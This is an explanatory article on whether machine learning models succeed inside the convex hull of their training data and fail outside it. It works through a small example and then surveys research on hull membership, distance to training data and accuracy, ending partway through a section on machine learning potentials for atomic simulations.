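# The Convex Hull of Training Data as a Model of Where Learned Systems Succeed and Fail

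## What the convex hull picture says

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to examples. An algorithm takes training data, which consists of inputs with known answers, and adjusts the function until its outputs come close to those answers. The fitted function, or model, returns an answer for any input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, so its users need a way to tell which answers to trust.

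A common rule of thumb says that a model is reliable inside the region its training inputs span and unreliable outside it. Each input is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number, so the training inputs form a cloud of points. People usually take the region to be the convex hull of these points, which on a flat sheet is the shape enclosed by a rubber band pulled tight around them. Statisticians were applying the rule to regression models by the 1980s, and neural network researchers took up similar language in the 1990s.

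The rule can mean either of two claims, which give different answers in individual cases. A data set small enough to check by hand shows the difference.

### Three test points

SAS, a maker of statistical software, teaches the subject with 14 training points. Each has two input features, X and Y, and a response for the model to predict. The inputs are (10, 90), (22, 75), (22, 76), (24, 76), (24, 78), (25, 63), (26, 62), (26, 63), (26, 94), (27, 94), (27, 95), (29, 66), (30, 69) and (30, 74). X runs from 10 to 30 and Y from 62 to 95, but the points form a rough triangle that leaves the lower-left corner of that range empty.

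We can test three points that are not in the data. The gap point, (18, 86), is in the wide empty stretch between the training point at (10, 90) and all the others. The corner point, (12, 65), is in the empty lower-left corner. The edge point, (24, 63), has three training points right beside it, the nearest one unit away.

All three lie in the bounding box, the rectangle that runs from the smallest to the largest value of each feature. The convex hull is the smallest convex set containing the training inputs, where "convex" means that the straight line between any two points in the set stays within it. The hull is generally smaller than the box when there are two or more features, but with only one, both are the range of the data. Predicting at a point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting at a point outside it is extrapolation.

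Membership has an exact test. Write the training inputs as x₁, …, xₙ. A new point z lies in their hull exactly when there are weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

The gap point, (18, 86), is inside the hull even though no training point is near it, because it equals 7/17 of (10, 90) plus 6/17 of (22, 76) plus 4/17 of (26, 94). The edge and corner points are outside the hull. At every training point, 9X + 5Y is at least 540, so it must also be at least 540 at any weighted average of training points, but it is 531 at the edge point and 433 at the corner point.

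With more features, nobody can find the weights or the dividing line by eye, but a computer can. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, write the test as a linear program, in which a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the n weights. One equation per feature makes the weighted average equal z, and one more makes the weights sum to one. A linear program normally also has a quantity to minimise, but here that quantity is a constant because the test only checks whether a solution exists. The solver doesn't need a description of the hull's boundary, which would be impractically large in many dimensions, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

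The remaining terms concern the process that produced the data. The support is the region where the training distribution has nonzero probability. Unlike the hull, it cannot be determined from a finite sample. If the process behind the 14 points never produces values in the empty stretch, the gap point is inside the hull but outside the support. François Chollet gives a realistic example in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. The pixel-by-pixel average of two images of handwritten digits lies in the hull by definition, but it is usually not a valid digit.

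Density is how closely packed the training points are around a given place. It is high around (26, 63) and very low around the gap point. "Out of distribution" describes a test point's source, not its position. New cases collected only from around (22, 76) would be out of distribution because the training data came from a wider range, but they would still lie well inside the hull, close to training points.

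Many papers say a model is in the "interpolation regime" when it fits its training data with zero error, wherever the test points lie. A lookup model that stores the 14 responses and answers every query with the response of the nearest training point is in this regime because it reproduces its training labels exactly, but it is extrapolating when it answers at the corner point and the edge point. Zero training error also doesn't imply that a model has learned anything useful. Chollet's textbook describes training a small network on digit images with randomly shuffled labels. The training error falls easily, but the error on new images never improves because there is no relationship between the images and labels to learn.

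### Two claims that come apart

The hull claim is that accuracy is high inside the convex hull and drops outside it. The density claim is that accuracy falls as training data near the test point become sparser or more distant. For the three test points they give these predictions:

| Test point | In the hull? | Distance to nearest training point | Hull claim | Density claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
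| Gap, (18, 86) | Yes | 8.9 | Accurate | Unreliable |
| Corner, (12, 65) | No | 13.2 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Edge, (24, 63) | No | 1.0 | Unreliable | Accurate |

An error at the corner point would therefore not be evidence for one claim over the other. Only cases like the gap and the edge can provide that evidence.

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a model may well do better at a point just outside the hull but close to known data than at a point inside it where the data are sparse. They still expect predictions outside the hull to be harder in most practical cases. They may be right even if the boundary itself doesn't matter, because points outside the hull also tend to be further from the data. Comparing accuracy inside and outside the hull would then favour the hull claim even if distance alone caused the difference. A fair test has to compare points on either side of the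 boundary that are about equally far from their nearest training neighbours.

The density claim also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how one measures distance. Changing the units of a feature can change which training points are nearest to a given point, but not whether that point lies inside the hull. For example, recording Y in units ten times as large changes the gap point's nearest neighbour from (10, 90) to (22, 76), and the lookup model's prediction there drops from 22 to 13. Anyone who asserts the density claim therefore has to specify which distance they mean, and whether they are measuring it between the raw inputs or between the model's representations of them (the lists of numbers by which it encodes inputs at one of its layers).

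### From regression to neural networks

Regression textbooks warn of "hidden extrapolation". Extrapolation is easy to spot with one predictor, as in a classroom exercise SAS mentions, where students project population growth far into the future and get trillions of people or a negative number. With several predictors, a new case can have an ordinary value on every feature and still be a combination unlike anything in the data, as the corner point is. An experiment that measures every combination of the chosen feature values avoids this problem because it fills in the corners of the box, but with many features it usually requires too many measurements to be practical.

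The convex hull was first used to mark where a fitted model applies. According to *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*, a paper on ecology, the statistician Cook defined an "independent variable hull" in early work on detecting outliers as the smallest convex set containing all the input points of a linear regression. Brooks et al. (1988), in *Characterizing the Domain of a Regression Model*, compared several estimates of a model's domain with the convex hull and gave a simple procedure for classifying new cases as interpolation or extrapolation. Chemists and ecologists, whose predictors are often strongly correlated, have since routinely screened new cases before predicting, sometimes with the hull and sometimes with measures of distance.

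None of this is a claim that a regression goes wrong at the boundary. When a reader asked about extending the method, the SAS author said the main point was that a prediction's standard error grows with distance from the data, which is closer to the density claim.

In the early 1990s, researchers began applying the terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" to neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Barnard and Wessels published *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers* in 1992, and Haley and Soloway published *Extrapolation limitations of multilayer feedforward neural networks* the same year. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) cites both at the start of a long line of work finding that neural networks extrapolate poorly.

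### Marcus and the training space

The best-known early version of the argument came from psychology. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) attacked the view that neural networks could explain human thought without any machinery for rules and variables. People who learn a rule can apply it to new items. For example, someone who hears "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip" will readily complete "a blicket is a…". Marcus argued that the standard networks of the day could not generalize this way.

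He assumed inputs made of yes-or-no features. An input lies in his "training space" if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, in any combination. Later writers often equate this region with the convex hull, but the two differ. If the training inputs are 101 and 011, the input 111 is inside the training space, although no weighted average of the training inputs produces it. The training space corresponds to the bounding box, so it would include even the corner point. The convex hull would be useless for such data, because every new binary input lies outside it. Each list of zeros and ones is a corner of a cube, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners.

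In the central experiment, Marcus trained networks to copy a string of ten binary digits from input to output. Networks trained on all 1,024 strings learned the task. Others were trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0. When tested on odd numbers, these networks did not copy the final 1. Given ten ones, they returned nine ones followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the number of units, the number of layers or the order of the examples made no difference.

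The explanation lies in the training algorithm, back-propagation, which adjusts each weight after each example to reduce the error. Each adjustment is proportional to the activity of the unit that the weight leads from. If the last input digit is always 0, the weights leading from it are never adjusted and keep their random starting values. The last output unit has a target of 0 in every example, so it learns to produce 0. Its weights change independently of what the other nine output units are learning, so their success at copying does not carry over to it. Marcus called this training independence.

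He did not say that the network had made a mistake. Always ending in 0 is a perfectly good generalisation from the examples it saw, though not the one people make. He also wrote that such networks sometimes generalise well inside the training space and sometimes do not. His argument therefore supports only the half of the hull claim that concerns failure outside that space.

Whether a test item lies inside the hull also depends on the encoding. The odd numbers up to 1,021 are inside it when treated as ordinary numbers, because they all lie between even numbers that the network saw, but they are all outside the training space when written as binary digits. Browne (2002), in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons*, simulated networks learning to copy their input and found that the choice of representation markedly affected extrapolation. Marcus had partly allowed for this,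 since his definition refers to the encoding as well as to the examples. He replied that any encoding in which units stand for a finite number of values leaves some features outside the training space.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), Marcus applied the argument to large language models in response to disputed results on logic puzzles. He wrote that networks generalise within the distribution of their training data, but that their generalisations "tend to break down outside that distribution". He presents this as the point he has been making since 1998. The two claims are clearly similar, but the boundary is less precise in the newer one. Anyone with the training set could check whether a string of digits lay in the 1998 training space, but it is far harder to say which questions fall outside the training distribution of a model trained on much of the public internet.

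### Chollet and local generalization

Chollet's version was about density from the start. In a 2017 post on the Keras blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, he argued that the mapping a deep network learns "quickly stops making sense if new inputs differ even slightly" from its training inputs. He called this local generalization and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle new situations with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, he argued, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to sample the possible inputs densely, whereas engineers work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. (The post also predicted that deep learning could not turn a product description into working software, however much data it had, a prediction that has held up poorly.) *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turned the contrast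 into a scale. Between local and extreme generalization it placed "broad" generalization, the ability to handle a wide category of tasks without further human help.

Chollet holds that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth and usually curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In his view, networks interpolate along this surface rather than by averaging inputs. He therefore advises in *Deep Learning with Python* that training data should cover the whole surface densely, especially near the boundaries between classes. A point can lie deep inside the hull of the raw inputs but far from the surface. Bonnasse-Gahot likewise understands local generalization as depending on closeness to training points, with no sudden drop at the hull's edge. He was replying to a 2021 finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that test points in high-dimensional data almost never lie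 in the hull.

### Why the picture appeals

All these versions rest on the idea that a flexible function is constrained near its data and can do anything elsewhere. In a small example from Marcus's 1998 paper, the training data pair 2 with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. Most people would pair 7 with 7, but a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the data equally well and gives 6. Although 7 lies inside the hull, the data determine its answer only with a further assumption about the rule.

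An assumption about smoothness limits what the output can be at inputs missing from the data. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 when the input changes by 1. If the data give an output of 6 at 6 and 8 at 8, the output at 7 must be within 1 of both, so it must be 7. At 9, beyond the data, the output can be anything from 7 to 9. At 12 it can be anything from 4 to 12, and the range keeps widening as the input moves further from the data.

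The same reasoning works with any number of features. Let r be the distance from a test point to the nearest training point, and suppose that neither the true function nor the model changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the labels have no noise and the model fits them exactly, the two functions agree at that training point. Each changes by at most Lr between that point and the test point, so the model's error at the test point is at most 2Lr. For the three test points above, this limit is 2L at the edge, about 18L in the gap and about 26L in the corner.

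The hull does not appear in that formula. It matters only indirectly, because r cannot exceed the width of the data cloud for a point inside the hull but has no upper limit outside it. The usual intuition for the hull claim is therefore mostly an argument for the density claim. It also concerns the worst case among all functions that fit the data and stay within the speed limit, and a training algorithm does not choose among those functions at random. A model that favors straight lines could be right at 12 and far beyond it.

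## How often a new point falls inside the hull

The hull claim can't explain why a model does well on new cases unless many of those cases fall inside the hull. With two features, most of them do once there are a few dozen training points. With a hundred features, almost none do, even if there are billions of training points from the same distribution. The reason is geometric and doesn't depend on the model.

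### One empty half-space is enough

A flat boundary through a new point z, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, divides the space into two half-spaces. If every training point lies strictly on one side, every weighted average of training points does too, so z is outside the hull. Conversely, every point outside the hull has such a boundary through it. In the earlier example, the half-space where 9X + 5Y is at most 531 contains the edge point and no training data.

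Now suppose the data are Gaussian, with d independent features that each follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The squared distance from the centre to a point is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so the distance is usually close to √d. In 100 dimensions, nearly every point is between 8 and 12 units from the centre.

A new point z at distance √d from the centre is outside the hull if no training point lies in the half-space that starts at z and faces directly away from the centre. A training point lies in that half-space if its position along the direction of z is at least √d. This position is standard normal, so the probability is Φ(−√d), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. The chance that at least one of N training points lies there is at most N × Φ(−√d), so z is more likely to be outside the hull than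 inside when N is below 1/(2Φ(−√d)).

This is only a lower bound, because another half-space through z could also be empty. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021) prove an upper bound in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*. If α is the smallest probability of any half-space containing z, then with 3d/α training points the hull contains z with probability above 1 − 1/2ᵈ, whatever the distribution. For Gaussian data, the half-space facing away from the centre has the smallest probability, so α is Φ(−√d).

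| Dimensions | Chance that a training point lies beyond z | z is probably outside with fewer than | z is almost certainly inside with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 in 10,000 | 640 points | 38,000 points |
| 30 | 2 in 100 million | 23 million points | 4 billion points |
| 100 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²² points | 4 × 10²⁵ points |

A training set of 50,000 points is ample in ten dimensions and hopeless in thirty.

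The centre of the distribution is far easier to enclose, because every half-space with its boundary through the centre has probability one half. Wendel worked out the exact chance in *A Problem in Geometric Probability* (1962). Fix N lines through the centre and put one training point on each, on either side with equal probability. That makes 2ᴺ equally likely arrangements, and the centre is outside the hull in those where a single half-space holds all N points. Wendel showed that the number of such arrangements is the same whatever the directions of the lines (barring coincidences such as three lines in one plane), which gives

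P(centre outside) = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)] / 2ᴺ⁻¹,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is also the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When N is 2d, that means fewer than d heads in 2d − 1 tosses, which has probability exactly one half. In 100 dimensions, 200 points therefore give the centre an even chance of being inside, against at least 7 × 10²² for a typical new point. The hull covers the middle of the distribution early on, but almost none of the data are in the middle.

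### A theorem about points in a ball

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, applied this kind of geometry to deep learning. They concluded that interpolation "almost surely never happens" on data with more than 100 dimensions, so current models must be extrapolating.

Their argument opens with a theorem about N points spread uniformly through a d-dimensional ball. They state that when d is large, a new point is almost certainly inside the hull if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. They credit the theorem to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. But the 1988 theorem is about whether all N points are vertices of their hull, so that none lies inside the hull of the others. This stops being likely once N passes roughly 2^(d/2).

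Any one of the N + 1 points could equally well have been the newcomer, so the chance that a newcomer is outside the hull equals the expected share of the N + 1 points that are vertices. For a newcomer to have an even chance of being inside, about half of the points have to be interior, whereas a single interior point breaks the condition in the 1988 theorem. The two events therefore happen at very different values of N.

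In a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, half of the volume lies more than 0.993 from the centre. The slice of the ball beyond a point at that distance fits inside a smaller ball of radius 0.117, which has about 10⁻⁹³ of the full volume. The half-space argument therefore implies that half of all new points are probably outside the hull unless N is at least about 10⁹², whereas the formula 2^(d/2)/d gives only 10¹³. The figure 2^(d/2) makes sense only for the innermost training point. Among 2^(d/2) points, the one closest to the centre is about 0.71 away from it, and the slice beyond that point has a share of the volume no larger than about 1 in 2^(d/2). That point is therefore close to being enclosed when all the others are still far from being enclosed.

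*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) gives the correct threshold. For any positive number x, the hull of N points fills a fraction e⁻ˣ of a ball in high dimension d when N is about (d/2x)^(d/2). Filling half the ball takes about 10⁹³ points when d = 100. The required number of points grows faster than any exponential in d, so the correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

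The ball is also the hardest case among convex shapes. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives a threshold of about 2.14ᵈ for points spread uniformly through a cube, or 10³³ points in 100 dimensions. It also contains a proof that the number of points needed grows at least exponentially with dimension for a broad family of distributions on symmetric convex shapes.

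### Hull dimension

Real images do not fill a ball or a cube. Chollet holds that they lie on a curved surface with few dimensions, which might make interpolation easy. Balestriero and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data by separating three quantities. The ambient dimension is the number of numerical values that describe each input. The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate an input on the surface. The hull dimension, written d*, is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. A wire bent into the shape of a spiral staircase has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a hull dimension of 3, because no plane contains it.

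Balestriero and colleagues estimated the chance that a new point falls inside the hull from 500,000 random trials per setting. For ordinary Gaussian data, the number of training points needed to keep this chance constant grew exponentially with the ambient dimension, d. It also grew exponentially for data along a single curve that turned through all d dimensions, although the curve's intrinsic dimension was always 1. When they confined Gaussian data to a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding ambient dimensions made no difference. They concluded that the only dimension that matters is d*, the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data.

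That holds for those three kinds of data but not in general. Suppose that every input has one positive feature out of 100 and zeros elsewhere, and that the training set has three inputs for each feature. A weighted average of training inputs can be zero in 99 features only if all its weight is on inputs that share the same positive feature. A new input is therefore inside the hull exactly when its value lies between two training values of the same feature, which happens half the time. Three hundred points are enough here, even though d* is 100. The exponential requirement depends on how the data are spread as well as on the hull dimension, so for real data it is necessary to test whether new points fall inside the hull.

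### Images in pixels and in network representations

Balestriero and colleagues measured how often test images fall inside the hull of the training images in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs of objects) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They started with a few pixel values per image and added more, either by enlarging a patch at the centre of the image or by blurring the whole image and sampling it at more places. In both versions, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of values grew, and it was negligible well before they reached the full image. The largest patches had 147 values, which is 19% of an MNIST image, 5% of a CIFAR image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

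If a point is a weighted average of training points, it remains one after the same coordinate is deleted from every point, because the same weights still work. Adding coordinates can therefore move a point out of the hull but never into it. So if part of an image lies outside the hull of the corresponding parts of the training images, the whole image lies outside the hull of the whole training images.

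They then tested whether using a network's representations instead of pixels puts test images back inside the hull. They used ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that turns each image into 512 numbers, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random. One copy of the network had random weights and another had learned to classify ImageNet. For comparison, they also took random weighted sums of the pixels. The table gives the average percentage of test images inside the hull with 10, 20 and 30 numbers.

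| Images | Random sums of pixels | Untrained ResNet18 | Pretrained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

When the pretrained network's 512 numbers per image are reduced to 10, 92% of CIFAR test images fall inside the hull. The share drops to 21% with 20 numbers and rounds to 0% with 30, and it can't be higher with all 512. Training did not pull the images inside, since a larger share fell inside with random sums of pixels, at both 20 and 30 numbers and on both CIFAR and ImageNet. The CIFAR and MNIST results are weaker evidence about learned representations, because the network wasn't trained on either dataset. It was trained on ImageNet, where the share is 1% at 30 numbers.

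Two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional representations can make points look as if they lie inside the hull when they don't. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular dimensionality reduction methods to plot all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. In every plot, many corners appeared to be in the middle of the rest.

Having few features does not guarantee interpolation either. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) report in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* that a considerable portion of samples require extrapolation even in a data set with 23 features and more than a million samples. They warn against treating every such sample as out of distribution.

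### How far outside test images lie

The membership test has a yes-or-no answer, so a test image counts as outside the hull even if it goes only slightly beyond the training images in one direction in which they barely vary. To find out whether test images' distances from the hull are trivial, Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, calculated the nearest point of the hull for every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR. This is a least-squares problem in which a solver finds the weighted average of the training images closest to the test image.

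Every test image in both collections was outside the hull. For CIFAR-10, the farthest was about 3,500 units away, measured as straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. Yousefzadeh gives this as about 27% of the hull's diameter (the rounded figures give nearer 26%). The diameter, 13,621, is the largest distance between any two training images. The 27% is for the most extreme of 10,000 test images, so it is not a typical value. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) puts the range at 1% to 27%. It also notes that the farthest images are mostly white or mostly black, so a large distance in pixel space can reflect brightness more than unfamiliar content.

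For comparison, two CIFAR-10 training images are on average 4,838 apart, and the closest pair are 701 apart. Yousefzadeh calls the extrapolation moderate. When he randomly shuffled the pixel values, the test images moved much further from the hull. He describes the increase as "orders of magnitude", which cannot be right for the farthest images because no two points in this pixel space are more than about 14,100 apart. The increase still shows that real test images are much closer to the training images than arbitrary points are.

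The point of the hull nearest to a test image is usually a blend of a few training images (26 in one example), and the closest single training image can be considerably further away. Moving a test image to this point visibly damages it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that a network with more than 90% accuracy on the original test images classified only 33% of these projections correctly. Accuracy was therefore higher outside the hull than on its surface, which seems to contradict the hull claim. But this is weak evidence about where a model is reliable, because the projections lack a clear subject, and Yousefzadeh and Mollick doubt that people could classify most of them either.

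Yousefzadeh also measured representations in a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself, which Balestriero and colleagues had not done. The test images were outside the hull in a layer of 4,096 numbers, and all of them were still outside after the network had condensed them to 64 numbers.

He bases his view of what training does on these measurements. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class, separated by decision boundaries. Inside the hull, nearby training images largely determine where the boundaries go. Outside it, the boundaries continue, and accuracy on test images depends on how they continue. Many continuations fit the training data equally well. For example, if a polynomial curve passes through n points with horizontal positions x₁, …, xₙ, adding any multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) leaves it unchanged at those points but bends it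 sharply further out. The added term raises the polynomial's degree, giving it more adjustable coefficients than it needs to fit the data.

Yousefzadeh argues that large networks need their surplus parameters for the same purpose, and that training then selects one of the possible continuations. In his small demonstration with two features, networks with 10 units could not separate the two classes, but networks with 30 could. He trained three 30-unit networks in different ways, and all of them fitted the data perfectly but drew different boundaries, most visibly outside the hull. In a later paper, *Over-parameterization*, Yousefzadeh (2022) claims to prove that surplus parameters are necessary for controlling the boundaries beyond the hull. But control is a stronger requirement than accuracy. If the true boundary is a straight line, a model that can only draw straight lines may continue it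 correctly with no surplus parameters. Neither the polynomial nor the two-feature networks can show that surplus parameters are why large image classifiers succeed, though the measured distances do establish that the classifiers' boundaries have to be right some way beyond the hull.

### Membership depends on the coordinates

All of these results depend on how the data are represented as numbers. Representing the same information differently can change whether a point falls inside the hull, as happens when ordinary numbers are rewritten as binary digits. Changing units or rotating the axes preserves weighted averages, and therefore which points are inside the hull, but a nonlinear transformation may not.

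If a single feature x has training values 6 and 8, the new value 7 is inside the hull because it is their average. If each input is instead described by the pair (x, x²), the training points become (6, 36) and (8, 64). Their average is (7, 50), so the new point (7, 49) is outside the hull. More training data won't change this unless it includes the value 7 itself, because the half-space y ≤ 14x − 49 contains (7, 49) but no other point (x, x²). Any such point would need (x − 7)² ≤ 0, which is true only when x = 7. The same reasoning works for any new value, so every new point is outside the hull however densely the training values surround it.

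With more features, adding the sum of their squares as one extra number has the same effect. The gap point (18, 86) was inside the hull of the 14 training points because it is a weighted average of three of them. Its sum of squares is 7,720, but the same weighted average of the three training points' sums is 7,824. Once this number is included, no choice of weights reproduces the gap point. The prediction problem has not changed, and a model that ignores the extra number gives the same answers with the same accuracy, even though all its interpolation now counts as extrapolation.

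Discarding information makes a new point more likely to fall inside the hull. If one keeps only the average brightness of each photograph, nearly every test image falls between the darkest and the brightest training image and so counts as interpolation, but average brightness is little help in telling cats from trucks. So a claim that a model interpolates or extrapolates is incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot can therefore reply to Balestriero and colleagues by looking for interpolation in representations with few dimensions.

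Networks classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even though every one of those images is outside the hull, both in pixels and in a trained network's 64 numbers. Being inside the hull in either of these spaces therefore cannot explain that success. Balestriero and colleagues made the broader claim that extrapolation "is not an indicator of generalization performances". They did not show this, because they recorded where test images lie but not which ones the models classified correctly. Testing whether hull membership predicts accuracy requires a representation with test points both inside and outside the hull, so that the two groups can be compared.

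## Does being inside the hull predict accuracy?

Barbiero and colleagues compared how well models classified points inside and outside the training hull on 109 public data sets, which had 2 to 3,758 features and 47 to 44,819 samples. They split each data set into ten parts and tested models on each part after training them on the other nine. The table gives average F1 scores, a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1, for three standard kinds of classifier.

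| Classifier | Training data | All test points | Inside the hull | Outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three classifiers scored higher inside the hull, by 0.04 to 0.09, with standard errors of at most 0.01. This supports the hull claim, but the difference is modest. The random forest did as well outside the hull as logistic regression did inside it, so the choice of classifier mattered about as much as whether a point was inside the hull. Scores inside the hull were also easier to predict. Formulas based on properties of the data set, such as the training score, explained 68% of the variation in logistic regression's scores inside the hull and 47% outside it.

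These averages don't compare inside and outside points at equal distances from the training data, so distance could account for the difference. The two averages may also come from different mixes of data sets. When a data set has more features than samples, almost no test point is inside the hull, so that data set contributes little or nothing to the inside average. If such data sets are harder, they lower the outside average for a reason unrelated to the hull's boundary. This effect probably matters little for logistic regression and random forests, whose test scores barely depended on the number of features. It may matter for the support vector machine, which had the widest gap between the two averages and a correlation of −0.43 between its test score and the number of features.

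### Squeezing a network's last layer

Bonnasse-Gahot measured membership and distance for the same test images, so their effects can be separated. He trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and others were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. He varied their width or depth to get better and worse classifiers, but kept the last hidden layer at 128 units.

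He argued that the hull of those 128 numbers is the wrong test for interpolation. If two units respond most strongly to different values of a single underlying variable, their activities trace a curve as that variable changes. The activities for a new value between two training values can then fall outside the hull of the training activities, as (7, 49) did in the earlier example.

To recover the underlying variables, he used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. He froze the trained classifier and trained the autoencoder to reproduce the 128 activities from 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. He then fed the reconstructed activities into the classifier's output layer and measured its accuracy on test images. If the accuracy matched the original network's, the middle layer must have kept the information needed for classification.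 He took the size of the smallest middle layer that passed this test as his estimate of the intrinsic dimension.

Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy. With 2, 4 or 8 numbers, almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images. Better classifiers needed fewer numbers, and CIFAR-10 seemed to need more than MNIST. Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that these networks interpolate, even by Balestriero and colleagues' definition, and that better networks interpolate more.

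His check on the method weakens that conclusion. He generated ten classes of artificial data with 32 features, put the class centres in a subspace of known dimension, and scattered points around each centre equally in all directions. The smallest middle layer that preserved accuracy had the same dimension as the subspace. But the data points filled all 32 dimensions, so the method measured only the number of dimensions that distinguish the classes, which can be far smaller than the number the data occupy. An autoencoder that passes the accuracy test may therefore have discarded a lot of variation, and losing that variation by itself makes test images more likely to fall inside the hull.

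Being inside the hull can be a poor guide to accuracy in such a space. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the last layer recorded only which of the ten classes the network had chosen, plus a little noise. Two numbers would be enough to represent each image, with the classes forming ten tight clusters arranged in a circle. A misclassified image would sit in the wrong cluster, usually inside the hull. Almost every test image would therefore count as interpolation, whether or not the network had classified it correctly.

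With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were outside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two groups. He fitted a logistic regression, which here predicts the odds that the classifier is right about an image:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × distance + c × inside + e × distance × inside.

"Distance" is the distance to the nearest training image, and "inside" is 1 for images in the hull and 0 for the rest. The last term lets the effect of distance differ between images inside and outside the hull.

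Distance from the training data mattered more than being inside the hull. Closer images were more likely to be classified correctly, both inside and outside the hull. Images inside were closer on average, which would produce an accuracy gap like the one in Barbiero and colleagues' table even if the boundary had no effect of its own. For perceptrons trained on MNIST, being inside the hull also improved the odds of correct classification after allowing for distance, but this effect was not reliable across the other networks, data sets and distance measures. The effect of distance was more consistent, though it did not hold under some measures for the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly.

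The regression does not settle whether hull membership predicts accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot compared the terms by their z-values, which measure how strong the evidence is that a coefficient differs from zero, not how much the term changes accuracy. Because the formula includes the last term, c measures the effect of membership at a distance of zero unless the distances are centred first. Few test images have distances near zero, so an unstable c is weak evidence that membership doesn't matter at ordinary distances. One of his distance measures, the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, also requires knowing the correct class, so it can't be used to predict errors on new images.

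A defender of the hull claim could also object to measuring membership in 16 dimensions. Eight were enough for classification, so membership in 16 may depend on directions that don't affect classification. In eight dimensions, almost every test image was inside the hull, which left too few outside to compare. The networks were also small, and the test images came from the same collections as the training data. The results favour distance over membership as a predictor of accuracy on ordinary test images, but they don't show what happens much further from the training data.

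Hulls can also be used to classify images. In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) drew a separate hull around the training images of each CIFAR-10 class, using the last-layer representation of a ResNet. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest hull gave 94.40% accuracy, compared with 94.37% for the network's own output, a difference of three images out of 10,000. This shows that the network had already separated the classes so well that the nearest hull nearly always identifies the class it would choose. But images inside a hull could still be no more likely to be classified correctly than images just outside one.

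### Training density and errors in atomic simulations

Physicists and chemists simulate materials by calculating the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but slow, so researchers train machine learning potentials to imitate them. These models describe each atom's surroundings, called its "environment", as a long list of numbers. When a potential works on a structure missing from its training data, researchers have often taken this as a sign that the training environments surround the new ones.

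Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning potentials always extrapolate, it does not matter*, checked this on three datasets. The first has 192,000 training environments from liquid water and 2,847 test environments from 54 phases of ice. The second contains crystals of six elements, with a random tenth held out for testing. They built the third themselves by simulating a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures from 50 to 400 kelvin.

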